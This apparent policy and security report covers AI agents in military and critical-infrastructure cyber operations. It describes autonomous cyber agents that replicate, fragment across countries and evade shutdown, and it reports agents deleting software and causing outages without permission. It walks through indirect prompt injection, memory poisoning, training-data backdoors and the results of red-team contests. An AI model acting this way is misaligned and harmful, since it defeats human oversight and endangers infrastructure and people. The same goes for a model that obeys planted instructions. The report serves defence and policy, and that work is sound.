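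Dubber and Lazar first argue that such agents are feasible. A standard model by the defence company Lockheed Martin divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to achieving the attacker's aim. They found AI tools that could already complete, or nearly complete, every stage except the last. In 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete agent, and they thought the remaining problem was connecting the parts and making the planning reliable.

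A hypothetical example shows why the planning matters. A state tells its agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent reads stolen documents and learns on its own that officials print the voter rolls a week before polling day, so it wipes the servers and backups the day before printing.

Dubber and Lazar then argue that states would build such agents and aim them at power, water and fuel supplies because threatening these services is a powerful way to coerce an opponent. An agent could also serve as a cyber "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. This would appeal especially to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. It would also let a vulnerable state avoid the second premise of the fragility argument, since no frightened leader would have to approve the retaliation. However, nobody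 could stop the system after a false alarm. Dubber and Lazar expect competing states to deploy such agents before anyone has fully tested them.

They argue that an agent is easy to switch off while it runs on a single server, but hard to contain once it spreads. It might copy itself to other machines, either because its designers wanted it to or because it discovered that copies helped it complete its task. It might also divide its model into pieces that run on computers in several countries, with spare copies of each piece. If defenders seized some of these machines, the rest could reroute their connections and replace what was missing, and the defenders could never be sure that they had found every piece.

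Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that a model spread over the internet would be slow, because its parts would have to exchange large amounts of data over unreliable connections. They consider this an engineering problem that a well-resourced state might solve within a few years. Their forecast depends heavily on that judgement, since an agent that needs a rack of specialised chips in one place is much easier to find.

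They also answer three objections.

Some critics expect autonomous agents to be too brittle to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because data travels in labelled, standard formats. They note that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 although neither could adapt to its surroundings. This is good evidence that simple software can do enormous harm, but weaker evidence that an agent will interpret its surroundings correctly. A data label may identify a server's address without showing that a hospital depends on that server.

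Others think that a large model would be noticed when it copied itself. Dubber and Lazar reply by listing thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that victims failed to notice in time. An agent could also install its full model only on powerful, neglected machines and leave tiny programs elsewhere. But running a model uses processors and electricity day after day, which gives the machine's owner more chances to notice it than a transfer alone would.

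Finally, Dubber and Lazar think a ban on these agents would fail, because offensive cyber tools are cheap and easy to deny, and because a state cannot show its exploits to inspectors without making the exploits useless. A ban might even make defenders complacent.

Dubber and Lazar propose three remedies instead. The first is counter-proliferation, which means preventing others from getting the agents. In the "Shadow Brokers" affair, a group published hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency, and criminals soon obtained them. Dubber and Lazar therefore want governments to avoid leaking offensive tools or giving agents to proxy groups. They also want researchers to weigh the risks before publishing models that can break into networks by themselves.

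The second remedy is defensive AI. Machine-learning systems could look for unusual behaviour in power stations and waterworks instead of known malicious code. Defenders could feed an intruding agent corrupted data, or lure parts of it into a closed environment to study it. This remedy depends on the fourth premise of the fragility argument, that defenders can deceive attacking agents.

The third is analogue resilience. Operators would divide their networks so that an intruder in a water system could not reach the power grid. They would keep manual controls, paper copies of critical records and ways to restart without a working network. Dubber and Lazar concede that most of this is old advice, which operators often ignore because of cost or because they trust their existing defences.

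A supporter of defences first could propose two of these three remedies. The disagreement is about the state's own agents. If Dubber and Lazar are right, a state that builds such an agent creates a possible threat to itself that even perfect protection against foreign theft would not remove.

### Proposals to limit highly autonomous agents

Dubber and Lazar say more about keeping agents out of the wrong hands than about how a government should control its own. Work published in 2026 on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) set out more detailed rules. A HACCA is an AI system that can start and sustain a complete cyber operation without human supervision. It needs the offensive ability to carry out multi-stage attacks on well-defended networks over weeks or longer, and the operational ability to keep itself running, which includes obtaining computing power, coordinating its copies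 and avoiding shutdown.

The definition also requires a HACCA to be able to match an operation by about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. The definition excludes most of today's hacking software, including tools that find flaws but depend on people to decide what to do with them. It also excludes an agent that can break into a network skilfully but stops as soon as someone closes its cloud account.

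The proposals treat HACCAs both as weapons and as potential actors in their own right. An operator might lose control because the agent pursues the wrong goal, an enemy takes it over, or many agents interact in ways nobody predicted. The researchers don't expect early HACCAs to survive for long on their own, but they doubt it will be easy to notice when later versions become able to.

They suggest four layers of defence against other people's HACCAs: delay the spread of the technology, harden likely targets, detect the agents and disrupt them. Disruption could include denying the agents computing power, for instance by requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities more carefully. The first two layers largely repeat the defences-first programme.

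The limits on a state's own agents are where this view becomes distinctive:

- A president or minister would have to approve high-risk offensive operations, after seeing a written assessment of the risks.
- Humans would watch any agent sent to destroy physical systems and be able to stop it at once.
- States would agree not to use the agents against hospitals, power grids or the systems that control nuclear weapons.
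- Each agent would carry a second, simpler AI system with the power to shut it down if it behaved strangely.

The last proposal is difficult to carry out. The owner needs a reliable way to stop the agent, but an enemy who discovers that method can use it too. An agent trained to avoid shutdown may also treat its off switch as an obstacle. For safety, the proposals would set the switch to stop the agent when in doubt, even though some missions would fail as a result. They describe many of these safeguards as immature or untested.

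ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's planned attack agent, shows how far these rules are from what armed forces want. The agent is designed to stay silent, so a human could hardly watch and interrupt it. The Army also wants it to destroy itself after it succeeds, whereas under the HACCA proposals, it would stop when something goes wrong.

Like Dubber and Lazar, these researchers doubt that states would accept a complete ban in the near term. They note that years of talks at the United Nations have failed to produce one for lethal autonomous weapons. But they think a state that cannot meet the safety standards would probably be unjustified in deploying a HACCA for high-risk purposes at all.

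Limits on autonomy can also conflict with putting defences first. CSIS wants AI to find and repair weaknesses at machine speed, although it expects human oversight to remain essential. A defensive agent that can disconnect computers across a power company in seconds might stop an attack that no human could, but it could also black out a city by mistake. Requiring human approval would prevent such a blackout and also keep the agent from acting in time to stop the attack.

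### Where the three views part

The three views disagree on seven points:

1. **How much danger autonomy adds to a state's own systems.** Supporters of offence accept some exposure as the price of speed. Supporters of defence would secure the surrounding networks before they gave agents wide access, while supporters of limits would withhold some powers even on a secure network.
2. **How easily an attacker can manipulate an agent through what it reads.** If this is easy, it counts against offensive and defensive agents alike.
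3. **Whether technical safeguards can prevent such manipulation.** Reliable safeguards would remove one of the main reasons for keeping a human in charge. If the safeguards only reduce the number of successful attacks, a state has to decide how many failures it can tolerate from an agent that controls a port or a power grid.
4. **Whether enemies can deceive drones, vehicles and weapons in similar ways.** An army that plans to win through faster machines needs those machines to recognise their targets. Dubber and Lazar worry less about a single rogue drone than about rogue software, because the drone eventually stops.
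5. **Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.** Supporters of offence emphasise that a company needs longer to install a patch than an attacker needs to write an exploit. CSIS replies that defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first.
6. **Whether a state can build and automate its defences in time.** Defences first loses much of its appeal if the work takes ten years and rivals catch up in one. Automation could shorten the work, but only if the state trusts agents with the kind of authority that supporters of limits want to restrict.
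7. **Whether offensive AI capability lasts without defences.** Those who would field attacking agents first need a lead that survives theft, imitation and retaliation for long enough to be useful. Supporters of defence doubt that such a lead exists, and supporters of limits fear what happens to the agents when it ends.

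## How autonomy enlarges the attack surface of critical and military systems

Two agents that run the same AI model can carry very different risks, because most of the exposure comes from what engineers connect to the model. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, compare agents on seven dimensions: how trustworthy the input is, how sensitive the accessible data are, who determines the sequence of steps, which actions the agent can take, what it remembers, which tools it can use and how people interact with it. They argue that more flexibility on any of these dimensions generally gives attackers more opportunities.

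### Adding capabilities to the logistics agent

Suppose Transcom's logistics agent starts as a read-only assistant that answers officers' questions from approved cargo and flight records. It takes in no outside data and stores nothing from a conversation after it ends. An attacker needs a staff account or a way to tamper with the model or the records. The worst outcomes are a wrong answer and a leak to someone who shouldn't see the data. A leak may happen without an attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an agent's search function can return documents the user isn't allowed to read if engineers haven't made it follow the organisation's access rules.

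If an AI assistant can read suppliers' emails and public web pages, someone without an account can put text in front of the model. That text may contain instructions (prompt injection) or false data, which Kim and colleagues treat as a separate kind of attack. For example, a supplier who understates the weight of a pallet can spoil a loading plan without giving the model any instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not detect it.

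When an AI assistant only produces answers, requiring a person to act on them is weaker protection than it sounds. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence* describes how an AI agent at Meta posted incorrect guidance on an internal forum in March 2026 without its operator's approval. A second employee followed the guidance and posted sensitive data, which stayed exposed for nearly two hours.

An agent's memory allows an attack to last beyond a single session. After reading a misleading email, the agent might store a note that a certain supplier's deliveries no longer need checking, and apply that note for months. Deleting the email does not remove the note, and if officers share the memory, the note affects all of them. Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning as an attack by someone with access to the agent's internal parts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also describe text that gets a model to write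 an attacker's instructions back into storage, so an outsider may not need such access.

When an AI agent has tools with write access, an attacker can use malicious text to make it change bookings, send email or damage anything else those tools may change. Agents can also cause this kind of damage without an attacker. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report about Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent that was supposed to upgrade a piece of software. Kiro purportedly deleted all of it to start again, without needing anyone's permission, and caused a 13-hour outage. Some actions can't be reversed. In a case from August 2026 in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an assistant that was booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and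 could not undo the change.

So far the agent could work under the permissions of whichever officer gave it a task, but to rebook flights overnight it needs its own account, with passwords or digital keys. An attacker who steals those keys can use them without the agent on every system that accepts them, until someone cancels them. An attacker can also act through the agent itself and exploit the trust other systems place in it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gives an example. As Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* retells it, an attacker gets into a procurement agent through a low-risk tool, then uses the agent's identity to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look routine because the agent was entitled to do those things. Nguyen traces the problem to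 access systems that assume each identity belongs to a person. These systems can't check whether an agent's actions match what the person who dispatched it wanted.

Finally, if the logistics agent is connected to others, such as a supplier's sales agent and Transcom's own finance agent, every message between them is another input that an attacker might control. Someone who can reach only the sales agent may be able to influence the logistics agent, whose requests the finance agent treats as trusted. The damage can then spread from one organisation to another. Investigators may also struggle to establish which agents took part, since some can create "sub-agents" for part of a task, as ASD notes.

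### Why the combination matters more than the number of parts

To steal data through planted text, an outsider needs the agent to read something the outsider controls, to have access to something sensitive, and to have a way of sending it out. The number of possible routes is therefore a product:

routes = untrusted inputs × sensitive sources × ways out

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

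| Version of the agent | Untrusted inputs | Sensitive sources | Ways out | Total connections | Routes for theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal analyst | 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Mail sorter | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Full logistics agent | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Full agent with one more way out | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 18 |

The internal analyst has the most connections, but an outsider has no attack route through it. Adding an eleventh sensitive source would not change that, while adding a single channel to the full agent would create six more routes. If Transcom stopped the full agent from reading outside text, all 12 of its current routes would disappear.

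An agent without access to any secrets can still be used for sabotage. An attacker who wants to cancel flights needs only an untrusted input and a tool that can change bookings. The count of routes also leaves out insiders and treats all routes as equal, although one route to medical evacuation flights may matter more than a dozen to catering orders.

An engineer could try to keep a supplier's email away from sensitive records by splitting the agent into one part that reads the mail and another that handles the records. This works only if the first part cannot pass free text to the second. Otherwise, the supplier's words can still reach the model that has access to the records. Counting components would not show whether the system is safe, because splitting the agent adds components either way.

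### Flaws in platforms, connectors and add-ons

An attacker may be able to exploit ordinary programming faults in the software around the model instead of manipulating the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 agent frameworks, with real exploits. Remote code execution lets an outsider run their own commands on the victim's machine. Such flaws often arise because a tool accepts whatever the model sends without checking it. For example, a tool meant to open files in one folder may also open any other file on the computer. A patch can usually fix such a fault permanently, unlike a model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

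Add-ons bring in code from people the operator may not know. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a malicious calculator that waits for certain prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges. An add-on can influence an agent before the agent uses it, because the model reads the names and descriptions of its tools when choosing between them. Kim and colleagues found attacks that hide instructions in this text. A legitimate add-on can also create risk if it has more access than it needs. The Five Eyes agencies warn about such unvetted components in GovCIO Media & Research's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

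Kim and colleagues reviewed work published between 2023 and October 2025 and list several security compromises. In one, prompt injection gave access to private code repositories on GitHub. Such an attack depends on the combination in the table, since the agent must read text from strangers while it has access to private code. In other cases, servers exposed users' chats and credentials, a failure that any badly secured online service can have.

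Software can change after an organisation has approved it. MeriTalk reports that, according to Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent, human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app had added Meta's AI. An inventory that listed only the app's name would not have shown that it now included AI.

### Agents on military networks

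The Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025. When the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, gave the same total in September and said that about half a million people seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. He compared this with roughly 80,000 users across the department when the second Trump administration began (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A headline the same week reported more users in one week than Mazol had given for the platform's whole history (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The officials may have counted different things.

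The number of agents is even less certain. Staff built the first 103,000 or so in under five weeks and had used them over 1.1 million times by mid-April, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office later claimed "hundreds of thousands" within the platform's first six months, but its head, Cameron Stanley, was still saying "more than 100,000" around the end of June (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

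The April figures average about 11 sessions per agent. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, so many of the others have probably hardly been used. An abandoned agent that keeps its data connections still adds to the attack surface.

Most of the uses officials describe are modest, such as drafting reports on unclassified networks for a person to review. But people need no coding experience to build these agents, which can draw on various data sources and be shared directly with colleagues, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. One person's careless choice of permissions can therefore affect a whole team.

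The Pentagon also plans to let AI read more sensitive information and work closer to decisions. Mazol said that frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which have extra restrictions. The battle-management project Agent Network is meant to put agents inside command-and-control systems such as the Maven Smart System, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

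Officials told Breaking Defense that they had plenty of safeguards, citing the agents' formal authorisation for unclassified work and a hard-working test and evaluation team. These are real controls, but the officials gave no failure rate and did not say how many of the 103,000 agents had been tested individually.

### A network that 600 organisations share

The top-secret network in Mazol's plan is the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS). Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, noted that roughly 600 organisations connect to it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*, he argues that agencies must set clear boundaries for autonomous systems, because the effects of one system's actions could otherwise cascade across connected networks. He was referring to the recent escapes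 of AI laboratories' agents, which had also shared information with one another. Shrader (2026), writing for the technology supplier Carahsoft, reports that agents capable of independent action were the main concern among the intelligence officials on Mathew's panel.

A simple calculation shows why the number of organisations matters. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance per year of giving an agent dangerously broad access, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one organisation does so is

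1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

An organisation with excellent security would then share a network with a badly configured agent almost every year. The 1 percent figure is invented, and the harm would depend on how well the network's owners have separated its parts. Mathew warned of a possibility and did not describe an incident on JWICS.

Pentagon officials reply that rivals will not wait. Graham reports that Andrew Mapes, a senior official in Stanley's office, described AI adoption as a race, and that Stanley rejected a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

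Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that armed forces that lower their safety standards to outrun China may install weaknesses that China can exploit. They compare AI with nuclear power, which engineers held to explicit limits even while developing it during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI systems.

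The comparison with nuclear power shows that speed and explicit standards can coexist, but it is less useful for choosing the standard. An engineer can estimate a pump's failure rate from the records of thousands of similar pumps, while an agent on a classified network faces opponents who look for its weak points and change their methods when one stops working.

### When AI connects to physical equipment

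In operational technology, a wrong command can cause physical damage that restoring a backup can't undo. For example, a waterworks might use AI to recommend how much chlorine to add. An operator can compare a displayed recommendation with the usual dose, but if the system can set the pumps itself, a planted document or a false reading might change the dose before anyone checks it.

Many operators keep the network that runs a plant separate from the one that carries office email. An AI system that needs both live plant readings and office documents creates a new connection between the two, and an attacker may be able to use it to cross from one network to the other. Engineers can reduce this risk by letting data flow only out of the plant network, but then the AI can only advise operators and cannot control the plant.

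Plants also put a high value on running without interruption, but giving an AI agent that goal can weaken security. The Five Eyes agencies, writing for critical infrastructure as well as government, give the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. It might pursue that goal by disabling security updates, because they require a restart.

The manual controls that Dubber and Lazar recommend therefore still matter, as do physical limits that software cannot override. In April 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other US agencies published a guide to "zero trust" in operational technology, in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the network. The summary in the DoW CIO's *In the News* mentions knowing what equipment is present, securing the supply chain and verifying identities. The guide is not specifically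 about AI, but a plant that has taken these steps can limit what a misdirected agent reaches.

Companies in critical infrastructure, finance and healthcare remain particularly cautious about full autonomy, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*. They worry about false alarms and accidental shutdowns.

### What governments advise

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published the Five Eyes guidance on 1 May 2026. They sort the dangers into five groups:

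- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** engineers connect the parts insecurely or trust a component nobody has vetted.
- **Behaviour:** the agent reaches its goal in a way its owner did not intend.
- **Structure:** a failure spreads through tightly linked agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** people cannot reconstruct why an action happened or who was responsible for it.

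Biometric Update reports that their central advice to organisations is not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and ideally to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A summary from ASD (2026) adds that organisations should deploy agents in stages, with continuous monitoring and human oversight. In July, ASD (2026) recommended logging the actions of agents that defend networks and having ways to interrupt or halt these agents.

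The guidance is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plans for JWICS, its top-secret network, because almost nothing on that network counts as non-sensitive. The department could still follow the advice on permissions and monitoring. Shadow AI Watch lists the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, among the guidance's six authors. The guidance is only advice, so an agency that ignores it faces no penalty under it.

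The US government is working on the identity problem separately. In February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Digital Watch describes as focused on verifying and authenticating agents. The aim is for an organisation to know which agents it can trust, what each may do and how to trace its actions. Such standards would make it harder to impersonate the logistics agent, but they would help less when the real agent follows a planted instruction, because it would pass the identity check.

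### Can automation shrink the attack surface?

People are also part of the attack surface, and supporters of automation argue that agents can remove some of the risk people introduce. This argument is strongest where current practice is poor.

When a team of twenty shares one password for an old booking system, any member can leak it, and nobody can tell from the logs who used it. An agent with its own key could make the bookings, so nobody on the team would need the password. An officer may hold permission to change flight records all year for a task that takes ten minutes a week. A well-designed agent could hold that permission for only those ten minutes.

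Both gains come more from better access control than from AI. A simple script with a short-lived key would provide them without reading suppliers' emails. If the agent keeps its permissions around the clock so that it can respond at any time, it recreates the standing access it was supposed to remove.

Human error is an argument for automation. Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a panel that employees make unauthorised or uncoordinated changes to systems. Software can follow an approved procedure every time. But Cossa also warned that automated systems can make thousands of changes in a short period. A technician who makes 20 changes a day and gets 1 percent wrong averages one error every five days. An agent that makes 2,000 changes a day and gets 0.1 percent wrong averages two errors a day, even though it is ten times more reliable per change.

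Khlaaf and Myers West object to judging AI by average human performance, because AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures. An organisation that has learned to catch the mistakes of tired technicians may not notice an agent making the same plausible mistake on every machine.

The published measurements do not show whether the benefits outweigh the new exposure. MeriTalk reports that one agent cut a cyber workflow at the Army's 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, but that figure does not measure errors or security. The Vanguard USA reports that Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, said the Army's monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90 percent, but it gives no false-alarm rate. The count of 19 framework flaws does not measure how often attackers have used them. Kim and colleagues' survey of 128 papers covers 51 attack methods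 and 60 defence methods, but those numbers partly reflect what researchers find interesting to study.

A fair test would give the same task to staff, a script and an agent, then attack all three. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measures that would suit this test, including the rate of unsafe actions and the time needed to contain an incident. Armies already run exercises in which one team attacks another's network, so they could make this comparison before moving agents to classified systems.

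## How AI agents are manipulated through what they read

Prompt injection takes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker gives the agent instructions through its ordinary input, which requires some access to the agent, for example through a stolen staff account. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or a packing list. The indirect form is the bigger worry for Transcom's logistics agent once it reads suppliers' mail.

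### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives its whole context, from the operators' standing instructions to a supplier's packing list, as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Engineers can put markers around the packing list to label it as outside material, and developers can train a model to ignore commands that appear between such markers. But the markers are tokens too, and ignoring the commands between them is a learned tendency that the model's architecture does not enforce.

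Databases once had a similar-looking problem, called SQL injection. Many databases take commands from programs in a language called SQL. Suppose a shipment-tracking website builds each command by pasting whatever a customer types into a line of SQL. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a shipment number can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the entire database.

Programmers can prevent it with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot and, separately, the customer's text to fill it. The database treats that text only as a value to look up, whatever the customer typed.

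A language model does not separate instructions from data. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security professionals against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. Inside a model, he wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, "there is only ever 'next token'". SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites because better defaults fixed the underlying flaw. He sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have a similar fix.

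David C prefers to compare an agent to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using them for the task.

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mostafavi (2026) overstates the problem by equating any untrusted text an agent retrieves with executable code. A computer runs a valid program every time, whereas a good model ignores most of the commands it finds in documents. Because an agent reads its instructions and retrieved text as a single sequence, nobody can guarantee that it will ignore a planted instruction. How often it obeys one depends on the model's training, and the measured rates differ enormously between models that all read text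 in this way.

### From a supplier's document to a wrong shipment

Suppose the extended logistics agent, which can read mail from suppliers and change bookings, is arranging the delivery of forty pallets of generator parts. An attacker could get the pallets sent to the wrong airfield as follows.

1. **Planting.** The attacker breaks into the mail account of a small subcontractor and adds a passage to a packing list. The passage may be in tiny or invisible print, so that a person who opens the file sees nothing odd.
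2. **Reading.** An officer asks the agent to confirm that the pallets will arrive on Friday. The agent opens the packing list, and its software adds the full text to the context, including the passage.
3. **Misreading.** The passage presents a new destination as a routine correction that has to be entered before anyone can confirm the delivery. The model treats this as part of the officer's task and not as a claim by a stranger.
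4. **Acting.** The model generates a command to change the destination. The booking system checks whether the agent's account may alter bookings. It may, so the change goes through.
5. **Reporting.** The agent tells the officer that delivery is confirmed for Friday. The officer learns of the change when the parts fail to arrive.

The attacker never accessed Transcom's network, and Transcom's software had no programming errors. As with the hijacked procurement agent in the Five Eyes guidance, neither the permission check nor the log would show anything wrong.

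People already use indirect injection outside the laboratory. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that some academics have hidden instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. The survey by Kim and colleagues lists more serious incidents, in which attackers stole sensitive data through malicious attachments and email forwarding, and exploited web-browsing agents to get into people's bank accounts. These incidents show that the method works in civilian settings, but they are weaker evidence about military agents, which usually read fewer documents from strangers.

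### Poisoned memory, training data and messages

A planted document can manipulate an agent only if it is in the agent's context when the agent acts. Three other routes let an attacker intervene earlier or further from the agent.

An attacker can manipulate an agent by planting false notes in its memory. An agent with thousands of stored notes typically retrieves only those closest in meaning to its current task. A false note about one supplier's customs paperwork can therefore sit unused until an officer books freight with that supplier. By then the note looks like the agent's own conclusion, and an investigator who reads only that day's emails will not find the cause.

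An attacker can also act before a model is trained, by posting documents on the public internet for a developer to collect as training data. The aim is usually to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

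Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with malicious documents mixed into the data. About 250 documents were enough to poison the model at every size. If the attacker had needed the same percentage each time, the largest dataset, which was 43 times bigger than the smallest, would have required about 11,000.

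The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. When armed forces fine-tune commercial models on their own documents, an insider might need to slip in only a modest number of files.

There are two reasons for caution about the result. First, the largest model in the experiment is small compared with current models such as Beam, from the AI company Reflection, which has about 501 billion parameters. Second, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters without knowing which pages the developer will keep or who will use the model.

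The last route is through messages from other agents. Suppose an attacker plants a passage with an instruction to repeat it in the reader's next message. Its spread depends on how many agents each affected agent writes to, multiplied by the share of them that pass it on. If each writes to ten others and 20 percent pass it on, each affected agent leads to two more on average, and the number keeps growing. At 5 percent, the average is 0.5, and the spread eventually stops.

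Those percentages are invented, and there is little evidence to replace them with. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that benchmarks concentrate on user queries and tool responses, while communication between agents remains largely understudied. It also found that few defences cover instructions that spread from agent to agent. The Pentagon's plans to connect agents for battle management are therefore ahead of the research on this kind of attack.

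### What the public competitions measured

The best evidence on planted text comes from contests in which people try to manipulate AI agents in simulated workplaces. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants competing for $171,800 in prizes made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 percent.

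The published success rates are higher, at 27.1 percent for indirect attacks and 5.7 percent for direct ones. These are rates per session, and a participant could make several attempts in one session, so 27.1 percent is not the chance that a single malicious email works. The gap between the two rates is more informative, because it shows that participants succeeded much more often when they hid instructions in material the agent retrieved than when they typed them into the chat.

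The organisers then reran a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. A single attack produced a violation in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. An attacker who starts with texts that have already worked is far more likely to succeed than the average contestant.

A successor study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), dealt only with indirect injection. Its 464 participants targeted 13 models in about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, the attacker had to get the agent both to take a harmful action and to give the user a final answer that revealed nothing about it, as in the generator parts example.

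Participants succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, and in 8.5 percent against the least resistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But over the whole contest, they found at least one working attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 percent), and on Gemini in all 37. The rate per attempt indicates what a careless or occasional attacker will achieve. The share of scenarios with a working attack matters more to a military planner, because a foreign intelligence service can keep trying until something works. In this contest, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off.

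Agents that called software tools, as the logistics agent does, were the easiest to manipulate. Attacks on them succeeded 4.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for coding agents.

The contest made attacks easier in one respect, because attackers saw the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A supplier's hacker would have to guess what the officer had asked for and what the agent's tools were called. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the contest's success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one exchange with the agent. A spy who had already stolen Transcom's documentation would be closer to the contestants' position.

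### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Newer models resist these attacks much better. When testers replayed texts that had succeeded in the indirect-injection contest, the attacks worked less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Kurakin and colleagues, who cite Google DeepMind's own safety documentation. But this test only measures resistance to attacks written for older models.

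Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the same limitation, which it states plainly. Reflection planted one fixed message, written as if from the user, in hundreds of simulated tasks and ran eleven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) through them. Without added defences, the message worked on Beam in 3.1 percent of cases in one set of tasks and 3.6 percent in the other. Across all the models, the rates ranged from zero to about 45 percent.

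Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker that learns from its attempts. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams wrote texts, saw how the target responded, posted notes for one another and tried again, with a limit of 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, the user asked the target agent to book a tutoring session, and the attackers had to make it record a set of health readings instead.

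Three open-weight models appear in both studies, and the results could hardly be further apart.

| Target model | Fixed message: success rate in Reflection's two sets of tasks | Adaptive attacker: scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Adaptive attacker: scenarios broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% and 0.2% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% and 0.0% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% and 0.0% | 99% | 99% |
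| Gemini 4 Argon | not tested | 13% | 34% |

Learning does not explain the whole gap. Reflection's message asked for suspicious actions, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address, which a model may refuse because it recognises a theft. DeepMind's team chose harmless actions to remove that clue. It also switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models. In a smaller trial with the filters on, a weaker version of the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts in 6 of 80 scenarios from an older benchmark.

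Harmless-looking actions are the right test for the logistics agent. Changing the destination of forty pallets is part of its routine work, so the action itself would not alert the model.

The attacker's skill mattered as much as the number of attempts. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack for 150 attempts when three less capable Gemini models wrote the texts, but it failed in 13 of the 100 scenarios when another copy of Argon wrote them. The stronger attacker was better at making its request look like a step that the user's task required. A model's score therefore goes out of date when a better attacking model appears, even if the model under attack has not changed.

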